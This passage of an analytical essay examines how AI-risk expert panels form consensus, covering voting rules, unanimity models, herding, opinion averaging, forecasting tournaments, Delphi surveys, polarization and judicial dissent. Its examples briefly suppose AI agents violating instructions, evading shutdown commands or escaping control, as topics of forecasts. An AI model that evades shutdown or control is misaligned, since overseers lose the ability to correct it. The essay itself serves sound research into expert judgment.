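| Chair's decision | The Chair chooses | The original, the weaker version or neither |

When 30 of 40 members support a finding, simple majority and two-thirds rules produce the same text. The rules differ only when 21 to 26 members support a finding. If four of the 30 withdrew their support, the finding would still pass by simple majority but fail by two-thirds. Unless the panel publishes the count, readers can't tell whether a finding had 21, 30 or 40 supporters.

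Requiring consensus shifts bargaining power towards the people who most dislike the sentence. The eight doubters could probably accept "some evidence suggests", since it is close to what they think. That softer version stands if the two who reject the sentence are content to be outnumbered. But if they threaten to block it, the panel may end up writing that experts "do not yet know" whether developers can control such agents, which conceals that three-quarters of them believe they do know.

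Strict unanimity gives those two members a veto. A minister reading the report would find nothing about control of AI agents, and might reasonably assume that the panel wasn't worried about it.

The table assumes that everyone votes and that the doubters count against the finding, but they might abstain. The sentence would then have 30 of the 32 votes cast, or 94 per cent, and still 75 per cent of the whole membership. The result here is the same whether the share is taken of votes cast or of all members, but it can differ. With 20 votes in favour, eight against and 12 abstentions, a finding has 71 per cent of the votes cast but the support of only half the members. It would pass under a rule requiring two-thirds of votes cast and fail under one requiring a simple majority of the membership.

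A panel also has to decide whether to vote on a conclusion or on the reasons for it. Suppose a strong warning follows if and only if AI agents already violate instructions and developers have no reliable way to stop them. Of 40 members, 14 accept both claims, 13 accept only the first and 13 accept only the second. Each claim then has 27 supporters, just enough for a two-thirds majority, but only 14 members support the warning. The panel therefore publishes the warning if it votes on each claim separately, but not if it votes on the warning itself. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Panels risk it when working groups settle separate premises and editors then write the executive summary.

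### How a unanimity rule can hide what members know

*Convicting the Innocent* (1998), a mathematical model of juries by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, showed that a unanimity rule can lead people to vote against their own evidence and can produce more false convictions than a majority rule. This challenges the intuition that strict unanimity is the most cautious rule a panel could adopt because a false alarm would have to convince everyone.

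In the model, applied to a panel, a finding is either true or false, with even odds at the start. Each member privately receives one independent piece of evidence, which points to the correct answer with probability p. All members want the panel to be right. They vote at the same time without talking, and the panel adopts the finding only if everyone supports it.

A member whose evidence points against the finding can still have reason to vote for it. Her vote makes a difference only if all the others vote in favour, because otherwise the finding fails whatever she does, so she should base her vote on that case. If the others are voting on their own evidence, 39 pieces of evidence then favour the finding and only hers opposes it. She should conclude that she has been misled, and so she votes in favour.

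Everyone with contrary evidence can follow the same reasoning, but they can't all vote in favour every time, because a yes would then carry no information and each of them should go back to trusting her own evidence. The model settles in between. Members with favourable evidence always support the finding, and those with contrary evidence support it with some probability s, at which they are exactly indifferent between the two votes. If a false alarm and a missed danger are equally bad, then on a panel of n members

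s = (p − R(1 − p)) / (Rp − (1 − p)), where R = (p / (1 − p))^(1/(n − 1)).

For 40 members whose evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, R is about 1.022 and s about 0.95. A member with evidence against the finding supports it anyway 19 times out of 20. The formula gives these results:

| Rule and behaviour | True finding adopted | False finding adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 21, members vote on their own evidence | 99.4% | 0.2% |
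| Unanimity, members vote on their own evidence | under 0.0001% | practically never |
| Unanimity, members reason as in the model | 53% | 22% |

Under a unanimity rule, the panel misses almost half of the true findings and adopts a false one about 90 times as often as it would under majority rule. Making the panel larger doesn't help, because the rate of false findings levels off at about 23 per cent.

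The figures for majority voting are much too good for any real panel. They depend on 40 independent pieces of evidence, but AI experts read many of the same papers and test results. They also depend on nobody talking before the vote, whereas the UN panel held more than 60 meetings.

Peter Coughlan's reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000), centres on a non-binding poll before the vote, in which members report their evidence honestly. Everyone can then see that the evidence points, say, 28 to 12 in favour. If they also agree on how much proof the panel needs, they will all vote the same way, and unanimity works as well as majority rule. Coughlan also pointed out that a jury's failure to agree usually leads to a new trial rather than an acquittal, which weakens the original argument further. The equivalent for a panel would be to return to the question in its next report.

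In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested a laboratory version of the problem with groups of three and six people. Under unanimity, many participants voted to convict when their own evidence suggested innocence, roughly as the model predicts. But the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what the model predicts. The participants seem to have voted strategically, but not with the precise balance the formula requires.

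Discussion fixes the problems with unanimity only if members have no reason to distort what they report. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006), David Austen-Smith and Feddersen showed that when members are unsure how much proof their colleagues would demand, they may not want to share everything before the vote, and that a unanimity rule makes honest discussion harder to sustain than a majority rule does. This seems close to the situation on an AI panel, where some members think a false alarm would be the worse mistake and others fear a missed danger far more. If one doubter can block the text, a member worried about the danger has a reason to hide her own doubts, and a sceptical member has a reason to exaggerate his.

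So the 1998 result is a poor forecast of how often a real panel would be wrong, but a weaker version of its central point still holds. If a panel requires unanimity and its members want different things, a unanimous vote may contain less information than it appears to. Softened consensus probably eases the problem, because a doubter can ask for weaker wording instead of blocking the text or hiding her doubt.

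### Who votes first

A vote can also lose information when members vote in sequence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside specialists questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and treats their votes as advice. For years, committee members usually voted aloud, one after another. The agency began moving to simultaneous voting in 2007, and explained in its 2008 guidance that members who vote late may follow earlier votes, perhaps without noticing. Members now vote at the same time, before they know how others voted, and remain accountable because each then states and explains their vote in public.

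A simple model shows how much damage the running score can do. Suppose again that each member's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, and that each votes for whichever answer looks more likely, given the earlier votes and their own evidence. If both answers look equally likely, they follow their own evidence. Once one side leads by two votes, the next member votes with it even if her own evidence points the other way, because she has one piece of evidence against two. Everyone after her does the same, so their votes add no information. The chance that the panel settles on the wrong answer this way is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16 per cent. A panel of 40 that votes simultaneously, with each member using only their own evidence, is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. The vote taken in turn may well look more convincing, because it can end 40 to 0.

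This kind of herding depends on what members care about. Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione showed in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (2000) that strategic voters who care only about the panel's decision can behave the same way whether they vote at the same time or in turn. Such voters already consider only the case in which their own vote is decisive, so seeing earlier votes need not change their reasoning. Herding becomes a problem when members also want their own vote to turn out right, or don't want to stand out. Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord found signs of herding in FDA committees that voted in turn, in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, so at least some experts seem to have these motives.

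The lesson applies only partly to AI panels. An FDA committee votes yes or no on a fixed question, whereas the UN panel negotiates sentences and has reported no votes on them. But when a well-known co-chair is the first to give his opinion of a draft, later speakers are in much the same position as late voters. Collecting written positions before anyone speaks would remove most of that effect and take little effort.

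Objections in a silence procedure also arrive in an order. If every member can see objections as they arrive, the first one makes the second easier to send, and the eight doubters in the example may all object once somebody has. If objections go only to the secretariat, each doubter has to decide without knowing about the other seven, and may let the text pass, believing that nobody else minds.

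## What repeated discussion does to experts' judgments

The members of the UN panel met online more than 60 times before publishing their preliminary report. People who talk that much usually come closer to agreement, which may be because someone produced evidence the others hadn't seen or because everyone compromised a little. The published sentence can be the same in either case, but only new evidence gives readers a better reason to believe it.

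### Agreement by averaging

In *Reaching a Consensus* (1974), the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of how members of a group move toward one another's estimates. Each member starts with an estimate and, after hearing the others, replaces it with a weighted average of everyone's estimates, including their own. The weights represent how much each member trusts each colleague, and they stay the same from round to round.

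Suppose three members put the chance of some AI disaster at 1, 5 and 40 per cent. Each weights their own estimate at 0.8 and each colleague's at 0.1. The most optimistic member's second estimate is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.3 per cent.

| Round | First member | Second member | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 5% | 40% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 8.1% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 10.3% | 27.4% |
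| 5 | 12.9% | 13.6% | 19.5% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| In the end | 15.3% | 15.3% | 15.3% |

Every round removes 30 per cent of each member's distance from the mean, so after n rounds an estimate equals 15.3 + 0.7ⁿ × (first estimate − 15.3). The three members end up unanimous, although nobody has learned anything about AI. The median triples from 5 to 15.3 per cent, so an official who compared the medians from the first and last meetings might well conclude that the experts had become more worried.

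They settle on the plain mean only because they trust each other equally. Suppose the third member is a famous chair, and the other two give her a weight of 0.3, themselves 0.6 and each other 0.1, while she keeps her old weights. A member's final influence is the sum of the weights that everyone, including herself, gives her, each multiplied by the giver's influence. The chair's influence is then 0.6 and each of the others' is 0.2, so the group settles at 25.2 per cent. If the chair were the member who started at 1 per cent, the group would settle at 9.6 per cent. A member who gives no weight to anyone else eventually pulls the whole group to her figure, provided the others keep giving her some weight.

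Real groups often stop well short of agreement, which DeGroot's model can't explain if everyone gives everyone some weight. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen dealt with this in *Social Influence and Opinions* (1990) by letting people keep giving weight to their first opinion. If each of the three members gives half the weight in every round to their original estimate and half to the average described above, they settle at 4.3, 7.4 and 34.3 per cent, and further rounds bring them no closer.

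Averaging can still lead to the truth. Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010) that a large group following DeGroot's rule converges on the right answer if the first estimates are independent and right on average, and if no member keeps a noticeable share of the influence as the group grows. AI panels probably meet neither condition. Their members read many of the same papers, so they may share an error that averaging can't remove. A panel of 40 is also small, and a famous co-chair is likely to have more influence than the other members.

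### Agreement by evidence

Ideal reasoners would also end up agreeing, but for a different reason. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people with identical prior beliefs must assign a claim the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* gives two reasons to doubt that the result applies to practical disputes: people rarely start from identical priors, and it is hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge.

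Sharing evidence can lead a panel to a different estimate from averaging its members' figures. For example, two members might both start at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. Each then privately sees a different test result that is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, and so multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 19, or 17.4 per cent. If they only compare figures, they will see that they agree and stay at 17.4 per cent. If they share the results, and the two tests are independent, the odds become 16 to 19 and both should move to 45.7 per cent.

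No weighted average could have produced that estimate, because an average always falls within the range of the numbers that go into it. But if both members had seen the same test result, they would have been right to stop at 17.4 per cent. They can't tell from the figures alone whether they saw the same evidence, so they have to tell each other what they know.

### Four months of argument about extinction

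The most thorough attempt to bring experts to agreement on AI risk through argument was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Hadshar, who wrote about it with the Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants. They forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

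At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament, with the largest disagreements about AI. The peer-reviewed version by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise found that neither group substantially changed the other's views.

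Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence about the future as ideal reasoners do. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will ever embarrass them. They point out that the strongest proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. The first observation is weak support, because someone who expects danger only from much more capable systems would make the same forecasts without any bias. The second is stronger, because the organisers could check what these people predicted about others' forecasts, and the predictions were wrong.

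Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reported that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on those questions. If one group had been clearly more accurate, the other would have had a reason to defer to its forecasts for 2100.

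The tournament is evidence that experts do not inevitably drift towards the average if they talk for long enough. But its forecasters did not have to sign a joint text. Members of a panel that must produce one document by a deadline have an additional reason to change their judgments.

### Eight weeks between the worried and the sceptical

In April and May 2023, the Institute tried again with fewer people, each of whom gave far more time. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and eleven were sceptical. The concerned participants were all domain experts. The Institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters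 and two domain experts.

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse without recovery, such as fewer than a million people remaining for at least a million years. For eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
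| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The concerned group moved five percentage points towards the sceptics, who hardly changed their estimates. The difference is smaller on a log-odds scale, where the concerned median covered about 5 per cent of the distance between the groups and the sceptical median about 3 per cent. These small shifts weren't all due to the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

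The members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and mostly wanted ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, would find before 2030 that AI systems could operate on their own in the wild and avoid being switched off. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

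The remaining disagreements were mostly about the longer term. The two groups differed on how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant field, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult for a very advanced system, and how well society would respond. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. Over a thousand years, and with disaster defined more widely to include very low human well-being, the median forecast was 30 per cent among the sceptics and 40 per cent among the concerned group. One sceptic wrote that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity ought to lead to the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. A panel of these 22 people might therefore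 find it easier to agree on recommendations than on a probability, although neither the UN panel nor the Safety Report makes recommendations.

Both groups also said they would learn a great deal from seeing that their peers had changed their minds by 2030. This might be deference, as in DeGroot's model. The organisers thought participants would more likely take such a change as a sign of surprising new information, though either explanation would produce the same shift in the numbers.

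The project described in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had only 22 participants, whom the organisers selected because they disagreed strongly, so it is weak evidence of how a typical panel behaves. The estimates also date from 2023, and the participants' present views may be quite different. Scientists in other fields report more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they hadn't, and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, which isn't possible for people who disagree about the year 2100.

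### Asking 272 experts three times

The Delphi method is designed to let experts exchange reasons without social pressure. Experts answer an organiser's questions anonymously over several rounds, see the group's answers, and can revise their own. *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial at the RAND Corporation in which seven specialists estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers differed by a factor of 100 and their last by a factor of about two, but nobody ever found out whether the last answers were better.

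Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the method on 24 kinds of AI risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The core team was mainly from MIT, and the 272 experts came from 37 countries. In September 2025, the experts rated the risks they knew about and could add their reasons. In October, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous comments, and could revise their answers. They repeated this step in November. The survey form automatically filled in each person's earlier answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

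The comments show that experts read each other's reasons. One expert was surprised that so few colleagues saw the arts and recreation sector as highly exposed to toxic content, and cited news reports about chatbots. Another dismissed as hand-waving the view that bias comes from developers' choices of data and training. For at least some questions, an AI-written summary appeared above the raw comments, so its wording may have influenced people who didn't read any further. The main results give the experts' final positions rather than how far they moved between rounds, but other researchers could work that out from the public data.

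Agreement depended heavily on what the experts were rating. They used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible those groups are for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus only if at least 90 per cent of answers fell within one point of the median and a majority chose the median itself. (The paper sets that majority at over 60 per cent in one place and over 50 in another.) Consensus was reached on 81 per cent of ratings where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable" and 14 per cent where it was "moderately vulnerable".

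The researchers conclude that experts agree most on who is highly vulnerable. The scale itself partly produces this agreement. A median of 5 out of 5 requires about half of the experts to choose 5, whereas a median of 3 can come from ratings scattered on both sides of it. The contrast is therefore real, but it is weaker evidence of what the experts know than it seems.

The experts agreed least about the worst outcomes. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society. On average, they gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe within five years without new safeguards (95 per cent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4). The interval covers only the uncertainty in the average, and individual experts "diverge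 sharply" on the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI welfare, where there is no historical record.

Readers could easily miss any disagreement among the experts behind the first finding on MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* page. The finding is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, but an average of 10 per cent could mean that everyone said 10, or that half said 1 and half said 19. When the experts each picked the three risks that worried them most, only 26.8 per cent chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks. Random picks would have given each risk about 12.5 per cent.

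Saeri and colleagues list several limits of their study. Their experts are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. The experts rated severity only in their own areas, where they might be especially concerned, and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues also describe disputes about responsibility as largely a matter of values, which another round of ratings wouldn't settle.

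Agreement in any Delphi study can also rise because people leave. If 15 of 20 experts rate a risk high and five rate it low, and three of the five drop out, the majority grows from 75 to 88 per cent although nobody has changed their mind. More than a fifth of the MIT study's participants did not complete all three rounds. This may not have distorted the results, but anyone measuring convergence should compare the same 214 people at the start and at the end. In a variant called the Policy Delphi, the organisers set out to find the strongest opposing positions, which avoids the temptation to count every narrowing of opinion as progress.

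### How discussion makes a group worse

Averaging keeps a group within its original range, but discussion can also push it outwards. In *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes* (1969), Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had French secondary school students discuss President de Gaulle, whom they mildly favoured, and Americans, whom they mildly disliked. Afterwards the students liked de Gaulle more and Americans less. Psychologists use the term group polarization when discussion moves a group further in the direction it already leaned.

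David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie found the same among adults in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They had small groups of residents from liberal Boulder, Colorado, and separate groups from conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change and two other political issues. Participants recorded their views privately before and after the discussion. The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative ones more conservative, and members of each group differed less from one another than before. Because the second set of answers was also private, the participants can't simply have been trying to avoid conflict.

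Polarization has two common explanations. The first is that in a group that leans one way, most of the arguments members think of support that side, so each member hears new reasons for what they already believed. The second is that people like to be at least as committed as the other members to whatever the group values. If the first explanation is the main one, polarization does involve new arguments, but they are a biased sample.

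The danger for an AI panel depends on its members' initial views. If the panel leaves out most experts who call catastrophic risks overstated, discussion could turn a slight tilt towards worry into a marked one, and the reverse could happen on a panel of sceptics. The persuasion tournament offers some reassurance, since its participants spent one stage in teams of their own kind and the organisers still found little change overall. Experts who have argued about AI for years have probably already heard most of the arguments, unlike residents who spend an afternoon on a new topic.

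Panels can also fail to use what their members know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. One candidate was clearly the best on the full information, and when every student had all of it, more than four-fifths of the groups chose him. In other groups, the experimenters gave each student only some of his good points, so he looked mediocre to each of them, although together they had all the information. Members of these groups mostly discussed what they all already knew, and fewer than a quarter of the groups chose him.

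Later researchers repeated the experiment in many forms. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012) and found that groups whose members held different pieces of the information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

Arithmetic explains part of this. If each person who knows a fact has a 20 per cent chance of mentioning it, a fact that all six members of a drafting group know has a 74 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.8⁶). A fact that only one of them knows has a 20 per cent chance. People also tend to take it as confirmation when a colleague repeats a fact they already know. On an AI panel, the most useful fact may be one that only one member knows, such as a detail from a safety test when the others have read only the published summary.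 Unlike the students, who didn't know that their information differed, panel members can ask the specialist on cyberattacks about her field if they know who she is.

Even when members say what they think, the order in which they speak can decide the outcome. Economists call the herding in the earlier model, where members vote in turn, an information cascade. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades among students in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Each student privately saw one ball from an urn and then guessed aloud, in turn, which of two urns it had come from. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which they could, and some led the whole group to guess the wrong urn.

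Panels that discuss probabilities get a milder version of this effect, since a number carries more information than a yes or no. Suppose the three members from the first example speak in turn, each stating the midpoint between their own view and the average of what they have heard so far. If the member at 40 per cent speaks first and the one at 1 per cent last, they say 40, 22.5 and 16.1, which averages 26.2 per cent. In the opposite order, with the same private views, they say 1, 3 and 21, which averages 8.3 per cent. Delphi organisers avoid this by collecting everyone's first-round estimates before sharing any of them.

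### When discussion improves estimates

In other experiments, discussion made answers more accurate. *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with a live audience of 5,180 people. They first answered questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and some then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers.

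Forecasting real events gives similar results. The Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers that competed in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014) that the teams were more accurate than people working alone. Delphi has also done well in experiments. Gene Rowe and George Wright's review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), found that Delphi groups beat a simple combination of individual answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary meetings in five, lost in one and tied in two.

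Exchanging estimates can make a group more convincing to a minister without making it more accurate. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich answer the same factual questions five times. When students saw each other's figures, their estimates moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate.

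Whether seeing other people's estimates makes a group more accurate may depend on how its members are connected. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola arranged 1,360 people into networks and let them see their neighbours' estimates. When everyone had the same number of neighbours, the average estimate became more accurate, because people whose first answers were far off revised them more than people who had been close. In DeGroot's terms, those who knew more gave their own estimates more weight. When one person sat at the centre and everyone else saw mainly that person's answer, the group moved towards it whether it was right or wrong.

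So discussion seems to help if people who know less can tell that they do. They often can on factual questions, and in a forecasting tournament the scores soon show people how good they are. An AI panel that asks what a group of agents did in a particular incident is in a similar position, because a member who has read the logs can show them to the others. A panel estimating the probability of losing control of AI by 2100 has no scores to learn from, and its members' confidence is a poor guide to how much they know. The favourable experiments carry over fairly well to questions about particular incidents, but hardly at all to such long-range forecasts.

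### Telling the two kinds of agreement apart

A panel could find out which kind of agreement it has reached by recording its members' private estimates before they talk. The table continues the three-member example, with invented figures for what a second private estimate might show.

| | First member | Second member | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 1% | 5% | 40% |
| After averaging | 15% | 15% | 15% |
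| After the third member shows the others a worrying test result | 33% | 35% | 42% |
| After the first member finds an error in that test | 2% | 4% | 6% |

If all the members move towards the middle and none can give a reason, they have probably averaged their estimates. If they move a long way towards one member in the week she circulated her results, the evidence is a more likely explanation. A reader who sees three estimates of about 15 per cent can't tell, without the first row of estimates, whether the members always thought so or met halfway.

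But estimates alone can mislead. The third row could also come from two members being swayed more by a famous colleague's opinion than by her test. Movement beyond the original range would rule out simple averaging, but polarization can cause that too. Each member would therefore need to explain in a sentence or two why they moved. The panel could also ask for estimates on a related question. Someone who now believes, because of a test, that AI agents can evade a shutdown command should also become more worried about agents that run on many computers at once, while someone who merely met a colleague halfway will often change only the estimate under discussion.

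An organiser who wanted firmer evidence could split the panel at random for the first exchange, showing one half their colleagues' numbers without the reasons and the other half the reasons without the numbers. If the first half revised their estimates as much as the second, the arguments weren't causing much of the change. With 20 people in each half the comparison would be rough, though repeating it over a dozen questions would help.

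Repeated surveys such as LEAP already keep dated estimates from the same people, but their members don't have to agree on a text. Panels that draft text could also record each member's estimates, starting before discussion begins, in a few minutes per question. A private first estimate is the only judgment members make before ties and pressures within the panel affect what they are willing to say. Members who expect their colleagues to see that estimate may adjust it, or defend it later out of pride, so the secretariat should keep individual answers confidential and publish the figures without names.

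Members can't supply these figures afterwards. In 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. In *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975), they reported that people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. After 60 meetings, a member of the UN panel who says she always thought a risk was serious may well be sincere but mistaken. To get these figures for its next annual report, the panel would have to ask its members about each new question before they first discuss it.

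## Personal relationships, professional norms and the cost of dissent

A panel member may disagree with the panel's conclusions but stay silent, because objecting takes work and may annoy people she will have to deal with again. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens on an AI panel. The best evidence comes from the US courts of appeals, where three judges usually decide a case by majority and any of them may publish a dissent.

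Unlike AI experts, these judges decide who wins a particular case, have to give reasons, and hold their posts for life. A judge who irritates her colleagues keeps her job and salary. If judges hold back from dissenting anyway, people who depend on their peers for grants and jobs probably do too.

### What a dissent costs a judge

In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011), Epstein, Landes and Posner, himself an appeals judge, model dissent as an economic decision. A judge who disagrees with her two colleagues dissents only if the benefits to her outweigh the drawbacks. She has to write an opinion she could otherwise avoid. She also makes work for the majority, who often revise their own opinion to answer hers, and they may be less willing to support her in later cases. In return, she may influence the law, improve her reputation or have the satisfaction of saying what she thinks.

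Some of this is measurable. In a random sample of 1,025 published appeals court decisions from around 1990, majority opinions averaged 4,733 words with a dissent and 3,354 without one. Hard cases might produce both long opinions and dissents, but a difference of nearly 1,400 words remained after Epstein and colleagues allowed for caseload, type of case and several other factors. The benefits of dissenting looked small. Later decisions in the same circuit (a region with its own appeals court) never cited 72 of the sample's 80 dissents. A dissent does seem to help a case reach the Supreme Court, which agreed to hear 9 per cent of cases with a dissent and 1.7 per cent of those without one.

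The model shows how much disagreement might stay hidden. Suppose a court has five judges appointed by Republican presidents and seven by Democrats. Appointees of different parties disagree in 40 per cent of the cases they hear together, and an outnumbered judge who disagrees publishes a dissent a quarter of the time. About 32 of every 100 cases then involve a disagreement, but only about eight have a dissent. That is close to the 7.8 per cent in the sample of published decisions. The match doesn't prove much, because judges who disagreed in only eight cases and always published a dissent would produce the same figure.

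If judges avoid dissent partly because it strains relations with colleagues, dissent should be rarer where the same few judges often sit together. Between 1990 and 2006, judges dissented in about 2.8 per cent of appeals across the 12 regional circuits. A court with 10 per cent more judges had about 6.5 per cent more dissents, which would raise the average rate from 2.8 to 3.0 per cent. Workload mattered about as much, since a court with 10 per cent more cases per judge had about 7 per cent fewer dissents.

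Two of their other findings fit the theory less well. In the early 1980s, the Fifth Circuit split into two smaller courts, and its dissent rate fell from 3.6 to 1.7 per cent. Its size had changed little, from about 15 judges for most of the preceding decade to 13 afterwards, and Epstein and colleagues concluded that a heavier caseload explained the fall. The theory also implies that the nine Supreme Court justices should be the most reluctant to dissent, because they sit together in every case, yet 62 per cent of their cases have a dissent. The three writers reply that the justices have fewer and harder cases, and that a dissenter among nine is often joined by others. This is reasonable, but it suggests that time and allies can matter more than how often people meet.

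In *The Elevator Effect* (2023), Morgan Hazelton, Rachael Hinkle and Michael Nelson studied the relationships between individual judges. The title refers to the awkwardness of sharing a lift with someone whose opinion you have just called plainly wrong. ABA Journal's *How collegiality can influence judicial decisions* reports that appeals judges who had served longest with the judge who wrote the majority opinion were three percentage points less likely to dissent from it than those who had just met that judge. For Supreme Court justices the difference was five points. These effects are large relative to the overall dissent rates in the cases studied, which were about 7 and 21 per cent respectively. Working in the same courthouse made no difference to dissent overall, but it reduced dissent between judges with opposing ideologies.

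*Getting to know you*, an earlier article by the same researchers (Hinkle, Hazelton and Nelson), gives two explanations. Justices may suppress a dissent to avoid conflict, or they may learn over the years which arguments persuade a colleague and get an opinion changed instead of dissenting. Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented from 41 per cent of Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinions in their first two years together and from 24 per cent in their last two. Her rate of dissent from his fell from 36 to 25 per cent. The later book gives steeper falls for both. Either explanation would produce this pattern, but so could a change in the cases they heard.

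People who barely know their fellow panellists can also be reluctant to dissent. In *Designated Diffidence*, Brudney and Ditslear found that trial judges visiting an appeals court wrote notably fewer dissents in labour law cases than the regular judges. The visitors had no long relationship with the panel to protect, but they may have felt like guests or thought the others knew the work better.

### How colleagues change a judge's vote

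A panel effect is a change in a member's vote caused by who else sits on the panel. Courts assign judges to panels more or less at random, so researchers can look for panel effects by comparing how similar judges vote when they sit with different colleagues. In *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004) did this in areas of law where they expected politics to matter, such as sex discrimination and environmental regulation. Overall, Democratic appointees cast a liberal vote 51 per cent of the time and Republican appointees 38 per cent.

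The rulings differed more than those averages suggest. As a rough benchmark, the last column in the table shows how often each kind of panel would rule liberally if every judge voted independently at their party's average rate.

| Panel | Liberal rulings | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Three Democratic appointees | 61% | 51% |
| Two Democratic, one Republican | 50% | 45% |
| One Democratic, two Republican | 39% | 38% |
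| Three Republican appointees | 34% | 32% |

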